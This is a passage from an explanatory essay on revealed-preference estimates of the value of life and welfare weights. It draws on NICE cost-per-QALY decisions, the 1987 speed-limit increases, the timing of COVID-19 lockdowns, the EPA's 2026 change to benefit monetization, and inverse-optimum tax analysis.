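It was also hard to tell which figures NICE had relied on. For riluzole, a drug for motor neurone disease, the guidance gave a cost of £34,000 to £43,500 per QALY. The supporting technical report gave £58,000, and a later revision gave £16,500 to £20,000. For the multiple sclerosis drug beta interferon, NICE's "best available evidence" ranged from £35,000 to £339,000, depending on how long the benefit lasted. Devlin and Parkin used the published figures as given and did not ask NICE what it had meant, to avoid explanations made up after the event.

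Ten years later there was much more to work with. Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2014), in *The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions*, collected 763 decisions from 229 appraisals. Cost per QALY alone correctly predicted 82% of those they could model. Without it, their other variables got 73% right, and adding those variables to it brought the figure to only about 85%. In their best model, the probability of rejection rose gradually:

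| Cost per QALY | Probability that NICE rejects |
|---|---|
| £27,000 | 25% |
| £40,000 | 50% |
| £52,000 | 75% |

The middle row is well above NICE's stated range. NICE's committees might have been more generous than its policy, or, as Dakin and colleagues caution, the model might not capture the reasons for exceptions that the policy allowed, for example when a treatment was innovative or extended life for dying patients. If it does not, its estimate of the threshold will be too high. The threshold also varied with the disease, from about £20,000 for respiratory disease to £46,000 for cancer and £56,000 for musculoskeletal disease. Dakin and colleagues could not say whether NICE cared more about some diseases or whether the treatments differed in other ways.

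Missing data matter too. NICE made about a fifth of the 763 decisions on clinical grounds or for lack of clinical evidence, without reference to cost-effectiveness. Of the 510 decisions with a usable cost per QALY, 45% had more than one such figure. Dakin and colleagues therefore ran the model 100 times, each time drawing one figure at random for each decision. When they used a particular figure from each range instead, the share of correct predictions rose to 93%. They concluded that about two-thirds of the apparent mistakes might come from not knowing which figure the committee had in mind, so NICE may have been more consistent than its record suggests.

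Drug companies often offer health services confidential discounts, so the published price can make an approval look more generous than it was. For *Appraising Drugs Based on Cost-effectiveness and Severity of Disease*, a study of Norwegian drug decisions, researchers formally applied for cost-effectiveness figures based on the negotiated prices. The authorities agreed on condition that the researchers did not reveal individual prices or the government's thresholds. The researchers had complete information for only 83 of 188 decisions, and they could not publish the government's implied value, although they had excellent evidence of it.

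*NICE decision-making ICER threshold analysis* (Taylor, Batteson and Critchlow, 2025) reviewed decisions from 2010 to 2024 and, in contrast to the earlier £40,000 estimate, found that committees had increasingly applied thresholds towards the lower end of the official range. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, which represents drug companies, paid for the study. Drug companies have an interest in evidence that NICE is strict, because they would benefit from a higher threshold. But a consortium of drug companies also funded Dakin and colleagues, who found the opposite, so funding alone does not explain the difference. NICE can apply a £20,000 threshold to ordinary treatments and still reject only half of all treatments at £40,000, if enough of the expensive ones qualify for special treatment.

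For cancer drugs, the quality of the evidence may now matter more than small differences in cost. In *A comparative analysis of health technology assessment decision-making for cancer drugs*, which covers appraisals from 2020 to mid-2025, drugs whose trials had a low risk of bias were significantly more likely to be recommended than those with a high risk. Drugs costing more than £30,000 per QALY were more likely to be rejected than those costing less than £20,000, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. NICE could still have cared about cost, since companies can cut their price until the drug is acceptable, after which cost no longer separates the accepted drugs from the rejected ones.

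The health service has a fixed budget, so money for a new drug comes out of other care. NICE officially aims to set its threshold at the cost of producing a QALY elsewhere in the service, because a treatment that costs more per QALY would displace more health than it adds. Such a threshold reflects the size of the budget and the productivity of hospitals and clinics. It would rise if Parliament doubled the budget, even if nobody's view of the value of health had changed. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-effectiveness thresholds or decision-making threshold*, argue that analysts should keep the thresholds they infer from decisions separate from the one they use to evaluate treatments.

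### Two consistent agencies

NICE openly uses several thresholds. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* reports that NICE's rules at the time raised the usual limit to £50,000 per QALY for some end-of-life treatments, and to between £100,000 and £300,000 for certain highly specialised drugs. An observer who pooled these decisions without knowing the rules would see NICE refuse one drug at £40,000 per QALY and accept another at £90,000.

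The same thing can happen across a whole government. Suppose that a road agency and a chemicals agency each consider four measures. The road agency adopts every measure that costs less than $3 million per life saved and rejects the rest, and the chemicals agency does the same with a limit of $30 million.

| Agency | Cost per life saved | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | $1 million | Adopt |
| Roads | $2 million | Adopt |
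| Roads | $5 million | Reject |
| Chemicals | $6 million | Adopt |
| Roads | $8 million | Reject |
| Chemicals | $20 million | Adopt |
| Chemicals | $40 million | Reject |
| Chemicals | $60 million | Reject |

Each agency's decisions are consistent, and with the first column, two thresholds predict all eight decisions. Without that column, the record appears to show a government that refuses to save lives at $5 million each and then pays $20 million. An analyst who looked for a single threshold could predict six of the eight decisions with $7 million, a figure that neither agency uses. Thresholds of $4 million and $30 million would each predict six as well, so the analyst could not tell which of these three very different values to report.

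The gap is still wasteful, because moving money from the $20 million chemicals measure to the $5 million road measure could save more lives.

Adding the agency's name to the model improves the predictions but does not show why the thresholds differ. The two agencies may have set their limits separately, without anyone comparing them, or a single cabinet may have set both because it considers a death from cancer ten times as bad as a death on the road. The eight decisions are consistent with either explanation. To distinguish them, the analyst would need a case where the chemicals agency dealt with an ordinary accident, such as an explosion at a plant. If it still paid up to $30 million per life, the higher value would seem to belong to the agency rather than to the kind of death. A limit of $3 million would suggest the reverse.

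## Changes in policy as evidence: speed limits, the pandemic and air pollution

A ban on asbestos shingles and a ban on a pesticide differ in many ways besides cost and lives saved. Studying a change in a single policy avoids some of those differences. When a state raises a speed limit, the roads and most of the drivers stay the same, and an analyst can measure the extra deaths and the time saved instead of relying on an agency's forecast. Similarly, when several governments face the same threat at nearly the same time, as they did in early 2020, an analyst can compare their responses.

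A change in policy gives better evidence of what a decision cost and achieved, but not necessarily of why anyone made it. For example, the 1987 court ruling on toxic air pollutants changed policy and raised the EPA's implied value twelvefold, though probably nobody's values had changed.

### Higher speed limits after 1987

In 1974 Congress set a national speed limit of 55 mph to save fuel. This was lower than the daytime limit in any state, and federal officials could financially penalize states that did not comply. In 1987 Congress allowed states to raise the limit to 65 mph, but only on interstate highways outside cities. Forty states soon did so, seven kept the old limit, and three had no such roads.

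In *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, the economists Ashenfelter and Greenstone treated each speed limit increase as a trade of lives for time. They estimated that the new limit raised average speeds by about 4%, or 2.5 mph, and the fatality rate by about 35%. Ashenfelter told a student newspaper that drivers had saved 45 million hours and 360 more people had died (The Daily Princetonian's *Professors calculate monetary statistical value of human life* (2002)), which works out to 125,000 hours saved per additional death.

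A companion paper by Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, explains how they isolated the effect of the limit. They had reliable data for 21 of the states that raised it and for the seven that did not. They compared rural interstates with urban interstates and other main rural roads, where the limit could not change, from 1982 to 1993. Drivers slow down when a road is dangerous, for example in bad weather, so a simple correlation between speed and deaths would be misleading. When they tried one, they found almost no relationship. When they used only the variation caused by the new limit, a 10% increase in deaths went with a 1% to 1.1% reduction in travel time.

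Before the change, drivers in the adopting states spent 6.122 billion hours on rural interstates and 5,187 people died there, which is about 1.18 million hours per death. The two estimates of the trade-off, 0.099 and 0.113, therefore imply that each additional death went with a saving of about 117,000 or 133,000 hours. Ashenfelter and Greenstone valued this time at the average wage in those states, $12.33 an hour in 1997 dollars. With the main figure of 125,000 hours, the calculation is

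125,000 hours × $12.33 = $1.54 million per death.

This is an upper bound on the VSL, because the states that raised their speed limits accepted more deaths in exchange for saved time. A state that valued a life at $3 million would not have accepted an extra death for $1.54 million worth of time. Adopting a life-saving measure gives a lower bound instead. The average excludes the seven states that kept the old limit, which may have valued lives more highly or had less time to gain for each death.

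In an earlier version of the study, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) put the sampling error at around a third of the $1.54 million. They also estimated the VSL itself from the differences between states that did and did not adopt the limit. These estimates were generally below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

Even the upper bound is less than a quarter of the $7 million median from American wage studies. Some of that gap may come from how Ashenfelter and Greenstone counted time. The companion paper calculates hours from the distance vehicles travelled and their speed, so it leaves out passengers. With an average of 1.5 people per vehicle, the bound would be $2.3 million. In his lecture notes, *Safety Regulation and Value of a Statistical Life*, Autor (2004) leaves open whether an hour of driving should be valued at the full wage. At half the wage, and without counting passengers, the bound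 would be $770,000. Counting the extra fuel and non-fatal injuries from faster driving would lower the bound further, while counting any pleasure people take in driving fast would raise it.

The trade also looks odd when measured only in hours. Graham and Vaupel estimated that people who die in car accidents lose an average of 41 years of life, or about 360,000 hours. On that estimate, people in the states lost nearly three hours of life for every hour of travel time they saved.

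Drivers might have switched to the faster interstates, which are safer than ordinary rural highways, and so reduced deaths on other roads. If enough drivers switched, the states gave up fewer lives than the calculation assumes, or none. Grabowski (2007) tested this in *Systemwide implications of the repeal of the national maximum speed limit*, using data from 1982 to 2002. Deaths on rural interstates rose by 36–37% after the national limit ended, and there was very little sign that either driving or deaths fell on other rural roads.

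The estimates for individual states range from –$1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin. A negative figure means that travel time and deaths moved in the same direction, so there was no trade-off to measure. The extreme figures are also the least precise, and a statistical test could not reject the hypothesis that the trade-off was the same in all 21 states, so the estimates don't show that Wisconsin cared more about its drivers. Ashenfelter and Greenstone used this spread to illustrate publication bias. The weighted average for all 21 states was $1.14 million, but for the three states with statistically significant results it was $2.31 million. If a different researcher had studied each state and journals had accepted only significant results, the published average would have been about twice as high.

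Ashenfelter and Greenstone need two assumptions to treat the figure as a measure of the public's values. The first is that legislators knew roughly how many deaths the higher limit would cause, and the second is that they voted as a driver near the middle of public opinion would have wanted. Ashenfelter and Greenstone support the first assumption with a widely circulated 1984 National Research Council report on the effects of speed limits, which shows that the information was available but not that legislators used it. They support the second by quoting an Indiana transport report that describes speed limits as a balance between safety and mobility. Autor warns that legislators may instead have served an interest group with very different preferences.

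The history of the 55 mph limit gives another reason for caution. Congress lowered the limit to 55 during an oil crisis and relaxed it in 1987, when oil was cheap. According to Autor, highway deaths fell by 15% in the year after Congress imposed it. An observer who overlooked the price of oil could have concluded that Americans had begun to value their lives more and later stopped.

### Lockdown dates in 2020

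*Cross-Country Comparisons of Covid-19* (Balmford, Annan and colleagues, 2020) inferred a "price of life" from the dates on which nine governments imposed lockdowns. A government that locked down on a Monday could have done so three days earlier, saving more lives at a greater cost to the economy, or three days later, with the opposite effects. Its choice of Monday therefore gives a lower and an upper bound on the price it put on a life.

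To estimate the deaths, Balmford and colleagues used a standard epidemic model that divides the population into people who can still catch the virus, people who have caught it but cannot yet pass it on, people who are infectious, and people who have recovered or died. The most important quantity in the model is the number of people each infectious person would infect if nobody were immune. They gave this number separate values before, during and after lockdown, and fitted the model to each country's daily deaths up to 9 June 2020. They then recalculated the deaths with the lockdown moved three days earlier and three days later.

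They took the economic cost from the International Monetary Fund's forecasts, as the difference between the national income it had expected for 2020 before the pandemic and the income it expected in April. Studies of the early months suggested that lockdown policy itself caused about 15% of the loss, and the rest came from the pandemic more generally. Assuming that the cost was proportional to the length of the lockdown, they calculated

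cost of three days = (3 ÷ days of lockdown) × loss of national income × 0.15.

For the UK this comes to about $2.15 billion. A three-day delay would have led to 32,000 more deaths, so by not delaying, the government accepted a price of about $67,000 per life saved. Acting three days earlier would have saved 20,000 more people, so by not acting then, it rejected a price of about $108,000 per life.

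| Country | Extra deaths from a three-day delay | Price accepted | Price rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 7,700 | $55,000 | $93,000 |
| Italy | 29,100 | $59,000 | $95,000 |
| United Kingdom | 32,000 | $67,000 | $108,000 |
| United States | 90,000 | $87,000 | $152,000 |
| China (Hubei province) | 4,000 | $108,000 | $202,000 |
| Germany | 7,900 | $525,000 | $1.0 million |
| Denmark | 500 | $807,000 | $1.5 million |
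| New Zealand | 72 | $3.5 million | $6.8 million |
| South Korea | 182 | $6.7 million | $11.6 million |

The highest figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the price South Korea accepted runs from $2.4 million to $101 million. The figures for Belgium are too low compared with the others because Belgium counted suspected as well as confirmed COVID-19 deaths.

New Zealand's price is about fifty times the UK's, although its three days cost about $50 per resident, compared with about $30 in the UK. The difference in price comes mostly from the number of deaths at stake, which was about thirty times higher in the UK relative to population. The virus had already spread much further there, even though the UK locked down two days before New Zealand.

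A government that knew its epidemic was more advanced should have acted earlier, so the UK's low price could still show that it cared less about preventing deaths. But this inference holds only if UK ministers knew how far the virus had spread.

### What governments knew in March

Balmford and colleagues anticipated this objection. They point out that newspapers had reported by 7 March that the lockdown in Wuhan seemed to be slowing the virus. They also point out, citing a tweet, that British scientific advisers had told the government about the benefits of a lockdown two weeks before it began. Finally, they argue that all the governments except Hubei's decided at about the same time, with nearly the same information.

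This is reasonable evidence that governments knew lockdowns worked. But to weigh up three more days, they also needed to know how many people were already infected and what the lockdown would cost. Balmford and colleagues fitted their model to deaths because testing was too limited for case numbers to be reliable. Ministers in March had the same unreliable case numbers and few deaths to judge from. The economic forecast dates from April, after these lockdowns had begun.

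When infections are growing exponentially, a small error about the stage of the epidemic causes a large error in the expected number of deaths. In the model, a three-day delay adds 32,000 deaths to a British total of roughly 40,000, an increase of about 80%. At that rate, ministers who thought the epidemic was a week less advanced than it was would have underestimated the deaths at stake by a factor of about four. If they also blamed the lockdown for the whole economic loss instead of 15% of it, they would have overestimated its cost nearly sevenfold. If ministers made both errors, the same decision implies that they valued a life at between $1.8 million and $2.9 million, about 27 times the published range. The death records and economic data would be the same whether ministers held those mistaken beliefs or judged the situation correctly and valued lives at $100,000.

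Balmford and colleagues reply that their assumptions affect the absolute prices but hardly affect the comparison between countries. That is true of assumptions they apply to every country, such as the 15%, but the comparison could still be wrong if some governments misjudged their epidemics more than others. The comparison between Germany and the UK is probably their best evidence, since the two countries have similar incomes and the statistical intervals for Germany's lower bound and the UK's upper bound barely overlap. Germany may have valued lives more, but recognising its outbreak sooner could also explain the difference.

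Governments also had different options. A country with an early outbreak had less time to prepare. Balmford and colleagues include days of warning in a separate analysis of death rates, but not in the price calculation. Each price depends on what people would have done without an order. Many were already staying at home, so a delay might have caused fewer deaths than the model predicts, and the true price would then be higher.

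Balmford and colleagues found that countries that locked down earlier tended to have shorter lockdowns, which would make acting early cheaper in the long run. If acting three days earlier would have saved both lives and money, no positive value of life can explain the decision to wait. The government must then have been wrong about the facts or wanted something else, such as the chance to avoid a lockdown if the epidemic turned out to be mild.

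A comparison with British health policy also suggests a mistake. After correcting for uncounted deaths, Balmford and colleagues estimate that the UK refused to save lives at just over £50,000 each. NICE's usual threshold was then £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year. The two policies are consistent only if the average person saved by an earlier lockdown would have gained no more than about two years of good health.

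### Official values in the United States

An analyst has to infer the value from speed limits and lockdown dates. American agencies publish the values they use, so a change is easy to see, but the reason for it may not be.

Whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test can depend on how much the agency values a life saved. With the values in use in 2009, a rule costing $7 million per life saved would have passed at the EPA and failed at the Department of Transportation.

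The values have also risen faster than prices. The EPA's figure rose from $1 million in 1985 to nearly $7.9 million in 2009, while consumer prices roughly doubled, so the real value rose about fourfold. If the VSL rises by 0.6% for each 1% rise in income, Americans' real incomes would have had to grow tenfold to explain the whole increase. Most of it must therefore reflect new research and the agency's choice of studies.

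The Department of Transportation's figure rose 56% between 2012 and 2025. Politics had little to do with the rise, since the department's formula kept raising the figure through three changes of president.

Other changes follow elections more closely. The Consumer Product Safety Commission issued its short-lived guidance under Joe Biden and withdrew it under Donald Trump. An administration can also keep the number the same but change which deaths an agency applies it to, as happened at the EPA.

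### The EPA's decision of January 2026

Long-term exposure to fine particles and ozone, two of the most harmful common air pollutants, is linked to asthma, heart and lung disease, and early death. For decades the EPA estimated how many deaths and illnesses a clean-air rule would prevent and gave them a dollar value. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) records that on 12 January 2026 the agency released an economic analysis announcing that it would no longer do so for these two pollutants. The analysis accompanied a rule that weakened limits on two other pollutants from gas-burning turbines. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) describes an internal email indicating that the same language would appear in all proposals from the agency's air office,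 including the repeal of greenhouse gas limits for power plants.

The EPA gave uncertainty as its reason, claiming in the analysis that past estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision" and that the effects had become more uncertain as emissions fell. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), a law firm's summary, the agency presented the change as one that would last while it considered other methods, and it would continue to quantify emissions reductions. The EPA's press secretary said the agency was still considering health benefits (LAist's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*).

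Critics read the decision as setting the value of these lives at zero, because a benefit without a dollar figure adds nothing to the total. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* describes the EPA's arguments as an attack on peer-reviewed methods the agency had used for decades.

Uncertainty is a good reason to publish a range. Suppose a rule costs $300 million a year and prevents between 10 and 100 deaths, each valued at $10 million. Its net benefit is then between –$200 million and $700 million, and an honest analyst would report that it might not be worth its cost. If the analyst leaves out the prevented deaths, the result is a precise-looking –$300 million, which is worse than the worst case in the range.

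Business groups had a different complaint, according to Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026). They had long thought the government gave too much weight to fine particles when it set limits on other pollutants such as mercury. If most of the benefit of a mercury rule comes from removing soot, a rule aimed directly at soot might achieve the same benefit for less money. That is a reason to compare the two rules, but the comparison would still need an estimate of what removing the soot is worth.

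The decision also affects what outsiders can infer from future rules. They can calculate a rule's cost per life saved without the EPA's VSL, but they need an estimate of how many deaths the rule prevents. If the agency publishes only a figure for tonnes of pollution, they will have to estimate the deaths themselves, and the values they infer will depend on that estimate.

If the value of zero were taken literally, we would expect the EPA never to accept any cost to reduce fine particles for the sake of health. But its method of analysis does not determine whether it will accept such costs, particularly when it sets national air quality standards, where it has long read the law as excluding costs from consideration. The people who breathe the air also made no decision on 12 January.

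### NICE's new threshold

In December 2025 the British government announced that NICE would raise its standard threshold from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. It was the first formal increase since NICE began work in 1999. The higher range took effect in April 2026 and also applied to appraisals already under way. In its slides on the change, NICE (2025) expected three to five more approvals a year as a result. It was already approving 91% of the roughly 70 medicines it evaluated each year.

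The increase was part of a trade deal with the United States. Under the deal, the UK would spend more on medicines, and its pharmaceutical exports would face no American tariff for at least three years (Office of Health Economics' *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*). The health department said in its consultation paper, *Changes to NICE regulations*, that it wanted access to medicines to fit the government's "wider policy agenda". The government also proposed letting ministers tell NICE which threshold to use, and exempting NICE from consulting on any resulting changes in method (The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds*).

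A model of NICE's decisions before and after April 2026 might show the implied value of a year of good health (a QALY) rising by about £5,000, even if the government valued health no more than before. The government was also buying access to the American market. If it valued a QALY at £28,000 throughout and now pays £33,000, the extra £5,000 could be the price of the tariff exemption. NICE's appraisals would not include the benefit of that exemption, because it goes to exporters and not to patients.

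The years before the increase would be just as misleading. British consumer prices rose by roughly three-quarters over the two decades to 2025 while the threshold stayed the same, so its real value fell by more than 40%. The new upper limit of £35,000 is worth about £20,000 in 2005 prices, well below the old upper limit. An analyst working in constant prices would therefore find that the value of health declined for twenty years and then recovered slightly, although officials changed the threshold only once, when they raised it.

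NICE also agreed to adopt a new "value set", the table that converts states of health into the quality weights used to calculate QALYs. If the new weights reduce the estimated gain from a £28,000 treatment from 1 QALY to 0.8, its cost per QALY rises from £28,000 to £35,000, even though its price and its effect on patients haven't changed. Thresholds from before and after such a change are therefore in different units.

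### When a change reflects the public

The timing of a policy change can help show whose values it reflects. If the implied value shifts on the day of a court ruling or trade deal, and nothing else happened that day to change what the public wants, the shift is unlikely to have come from the public. If many separate governments make the same choice without such pressure, and keep it after their leaders change, public preferences become a more plausible explanation.

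The speed limits come closest to meeting this standard. Ashenfelter and Greenstone note that none of the states that raised the limit in the late 1980s went back. After Congress repealed the national limit in 1995, many states went further. By the end of 1997, 26 states had limits of 70 or 75 mph on rural interstates, Montana had no daytime limit, and only three states still had a 55 mph limit. This pattern is hard to explain if most voters wanted slower roads. But it supports only the claim that they preferred the faster roads, not that they would accept one more death in exchange for $1.54 million worth of time. Voters could notice that their journeys were shorter, but few could have known which crashes the higher limit had caused.

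Elections connect a government's other choices to the public only weakly, because voters choose between whole programmes. Someone who voted for Trump because of immigration or prices did not express a view about how the EPA should value deaths from soot. When the British threshold rose, NICE's chief executive, Samantha Roberts, defended the increase by arguing that in a tax-funded health service the government should decide how much to spend on health (Building Better Healthcare's *NICE hikes cost-effectiveness threshold for new NHS drugs* (2025)). Her argument concerns who has the authority to set the figure, and a government with that authority can still choose a figure that most taxpayers would reject if asked.

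## Values inferred from taxes and foreign aid

Most rich countries tax high earners more heavily than low earners, pay out some of the revenue as benefits, and send a little abroad as aid. Economists have used these choices to infer *welfare weights*, the value a policy implicitly places on an extra dollar for one person relative to an extra dollar for another. If a government places a weight of 1.2 on a cleaner's dollar and 0.6 on a surgeon's, it would take up to two dollars from the surgeon to give one to the cleaner.

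Tax rates have an advantage over safety rules as evidence, because legislators can change them by small amounts. A legislature that keeps a rate at 50% has chosen it over both 49% and 51%, so the lower and upper bounds on its values are close together. But the analyst has to assume that legislators consider the present tax system the best available, not merely better than some alternative they rejected.

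### Running tax theory backwards

Ordinary optimal tax theory, which James Mirrlees pioneered in 1971, starts from a value judgment about how much weight to give people at each level of income. Economists then estimate how much less those people would earn if the government taxed them more, and derive the best tax schedule. The *inverse-optimum method* uses the same estimates of behaviour but starts from the actual tax schedule and solves for the weights.

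*A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights* (Isaak and Jessen, 2023) states the principle that, if the tax system is optimal, the cost of giving one euro to a group must equal the weighted benefit. For each percentile of the income distribution, the paper calculates what it would cost the government to transfer €100 to the people in it. This cost differs from €100 because a tax change affects how much people work, so the paper estimates a model of labour supply and uses it to simulate how people would react to a small tax cut at that point in the distribution.

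Suppose that giving low earners €100 costs the treasury €120, because some people work less to qualify. A €100 tax cut for top earners costs only €60, because they earn more and pay tax on the extra income. The government could then take €200 from top earners, collect €120 because they would earn less, and use it to give low earners €100. If it is content with the current system, it must think a low earner's euro is worth twice a top earner's. It would tax top earners more if it thought the ratio was three, and less if it thought the two were worth the same.

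### What a top tax rate implies

For the highest earners, the calculation reduces to a short formula:

g = 1 – a × e × t ÷ (1 – t),

where g is the implied weight on a top earner's dollar, t is the top tax rate, e measures how strongly taxable income responds to taxes, and a describes how incomes are distributed at the top.

Suppose a country taxes income above $300,000 at 50%, and the people above that threshold earn $900,000 on average. The parameter a is their average income divided by the amount by which it exceeds the threshold, so a = 900,000 ÷ 600,000 = 1.5. If the government raises the rate to 51% and nobody changes their behaviour, top earners pay an average of $6,000 more each, which is 1% of $600,000.

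But top earners react, because they now keep 49 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, which is 2% less. The elasticity of taxable income, e, is the percentage by which their income falls when the share they keep falls by 1%. If e is 0.25, their income falls by 0.5%, or $4,500, and the treasury loses half of that, $2,250, which leaves it a net gain of $3,750.

The top earner is worse off by about $6,000. She also loses the after-tax pay on the $4,500 she no longer earns, but not having to work for it roughly makes up for that loss. The treasury gains 62.5 cents for each dollar the increase costs her. A government that stops at 50% must value her dollar at 62.5 cents of public money, because it would raise the rate if it valued her dollar less.

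The implied weight changes a lot with the elasticity, even though the tax rate is 50% in every row of this table:

| Elasticity of taxable income | Net revenue from the $6,000 increase | Implied weight on a top earner's dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $5,100 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | $3,750 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | $1,500 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | –$1,200 | –0.2 |

This range is realistic. *Why World Redistribution Fails* (Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki, 2002) cites American research suggesting that 0.6 may be appropriate. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) reports that around 2002 the Dutch government's economic bureau used estimates that come to about 0.25. With the American figure, a 50% rate implies a weight of 0.1 on top earners, less than a sixth of the weight implied by the Dutch figure.

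Inferring legislators' values from a tax rate requires knowing what they believed about the elasticity. If two governments both put a weight of 0.25 on a top earner's dollar, the one that thought the elasticity was 0.5 would choose a rate of 50%, and the one that thought it was 0.25 would choose 67%. An observer who assumed the same elasticity for both would wrongly conclude that the second government cared less about the rich.

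The last row of the table has a negative weight. If the elasticity is 0.8, cutting the tax would leave top earners better off and bring in more revenue, so everyone could gain. Taken literally, a negative weight means the government would give up revenue to make the rich poorer. Legislators more likely believe the elasticity is lower, or have never done the calculation. The weight reaches zero at the rate that raises the most revenue, which is 1 ÷ (1 + a × e). In this example, that rate is 73% if the elasticity is 0.25 and 57% if it is 0.5.

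Negative weights can be useful even to an analyst who doesn't care what the government values. If the elasticity is right, they indicate waste under almost any set of values, as do unequal marginal costs in two life-saving programmes. Jacobs and colleagues mention a German study that used the method to look for tax reforms that would make some people better off and nobody worse off.

### Results from Norway, France and the United States

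Economists applied the idea to taxes on goods before they applied it to income tax. Christiansen and Jansen (1978), in *Implicit Social Preferences in the Norwegian System of Indirect Taxation*, used a 1973 survey of what Norwegian households bought. If poor households spend a larger share of their budget on bread than rich ones do, a low tax on bread favours the poor. The pattern of tax rates across many goods therefore implies how fast the weight the government gives a household falls as its income rises. Economists express this as another elasticity. If it is –1, a household with twice the income has half the weight, and if it is –2, a quarter.

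Christiansen and Jansen also estimated how much weight the government implicitly gave to the social costs of consumption. They needed this estimate because a government may tax a good such as alcohol heavily either because it puts little weight on the buyers' money or because it wants them to drink less, since drinking harms others. An analyst who ignored the second reason would misread a tax meant to reduce drinking as evidence that the government puts less weight on the buyers' money.

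Bourguignon and Spadaro (2012), in *Tax-benefit revealed social preferences*, applied the method to the French system of taxes and benefits. They used the distribution of income before and after redistribution, along with people's marginal tax rates, to work out what social objective would make those rates optimal. Under some plausible assumptions about how much people adjust their work in response to taxes, they found that the French system put negative weights on the richest taxpayers.

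According to Jacobs and colleagues, a Danish study also found negative weights for top earners, but British and American studies did not. In the United States since the Reagan administration, top earners' weights have not been much lower than those of people with average incomes. In Britain under Margaret Thatcher, top earners had relatively large weights.

These comparisons are reliable only if the elasticity for each country is right. If the French respond to taxes less than an analyst assumes and Americans respond more, part of the apparent difference in values is a difference in behaviour. *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* (2014) reduces this problem by estimating labour supply elasticities for 17 EU countries and the United States from the same data it uses to calculate the weights. But the legislators in each country may not have had estimates like these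 in mind.

Economists who evaluate a policy need some way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, hoped to infer these weights from actual policy so that economists would not have to choose them themselves. When they applied the method to American tax policy from 1979 to 2010, they concluded that the results either undermine its use as a moral guide or contradict assumptions that economists routinely make about welfare. They thought the best first explanation was that biases in the political system make tax policy depart from what society prefers, in which case the inferred weights reflect American politics more than American values.

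### Weights as prices

In *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, Hendren (2020) uses the same weights without claiming that they reveal anyone's values. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a policy is efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Economists usually apply the test by adding up everyone's gains and losses in dollars. Hendren points out that compensation has to go through the tax system, where transfers change how much people earn. He therefore weights each person's gain by what it would cost the government to give a dollar to someone with that income.

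For the United States, Hendren estimates that a gain to the poor should count about 1.5 to 2 times as much as a gain to the rich, because making taxes less progressive could turn $1 of benefit to the poor into $1.50 to $2 of benefit to the rich. Suppose a housing policy gives poor people $100 million and costs rich people $140 million. Without weighting, the policy has a net loss of $40 million. But giving the poor the same $100 million through the tax system would cost the rich $150 million to $200 million, so the housing policy is cheaper.

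Hendren used the weights to compare incomes over time and between countries. He estimates that American economic growth was 15–20% lower than national income figures suggest, because inequality increased. He also found that the United States could not reproduce the income distribution of Austria or the Netherlands, although its national income per person is higher, because the redistribution required would shrink total income too much.

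On this interpretation, a weight is a price, like a rule's cost per life saved. The analyst must also assume that the government considered the price and chose to stop there before concluding that it thinks the trade is exactly fair.

### Four Dutch parties

Many governments shape a national tax system, so it is hard to say whose values its weights would represent. The weights implied by a party's election programme are easier to attribute. Jacobs and colleagues could calculate them for rival parties because of an unusual Dutch custom. Since 1986, the main parties have voluntarily submitted detailed plans to CPB, the government's economic bureau, which publishes their expected effects on the budget, the economy and people's incomes. The 2012 coalition agreement drew heavily on election programmes, where 92% of its measures had already appeared.

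The custom also reduces uncertainty about what the parties believed. CPB assessed every party with the same estimates of how people respond to taxes, and the parties mostly treated its analysis as authoritative. Jacobs and colleagues used those estimates too, so they knew better than most researchers what the decision-makers had been told.

They studied four parties in the 2002 election: the left-wing Socialist Party, the centre-left Labour Party, the centre-right Christian Democrats and the right-wing VVD. Using data on the earnings of 29,229 employees, they calculated how much of a 3% pay rise each would lose to taxes and reduced benefits under the existing rules. They then estimated how each party's plan would change that share.

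The Socialists wanted a new top tax rate of 72% on incomes above €213,358 and a 5% increase in social assistance. The VVD wanted to cut the top rate by three percentage points and withdraw subsidies more gradually as incomes rose. As expected, the two left-wing parties' plans implied more weight on the poor and less on the rich than the two right-wing parties' plans did.

But the differences were small. On a measure based on the variance of the weights, the Labour and VVD plans differed from the existing system by 2–3%, the Christian Democrats' by 5% and the Socialists' by 14%. All four parties gave their highest weights to people with middle incomes. In the existing system, the weight rose from the working poor to about the 25th percentile of earnings, stayed roughly level until the middle of the distribution, and then fell until it was slightly negative at the top. No party's plan changed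 this pattern much, though the Socialists' plan made the middle stand out more.

The high weight on the middle comes mainly from where Dutch earners are concentrated. Giving €100 only to people who earn about €20,000 requires a lower marginal tax rate just below that income and a higher one just above it, so that better-paid people don't receive the money too. People just below then earn a little more and people just above a little less. In the Netherlands, the number of earners and the marginal tax rate both rose with income up to about €30,000, where many households were losing rent and child subsidies. The treasury would lose more tax from the people above than it gained from the people below, so each €100 given would cost more than €100. If the tax system is optimal, the people who receive this money must have a high weight. Hendren's weights for the United States, which has a smaller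 middle class, fall steadily as income rises.

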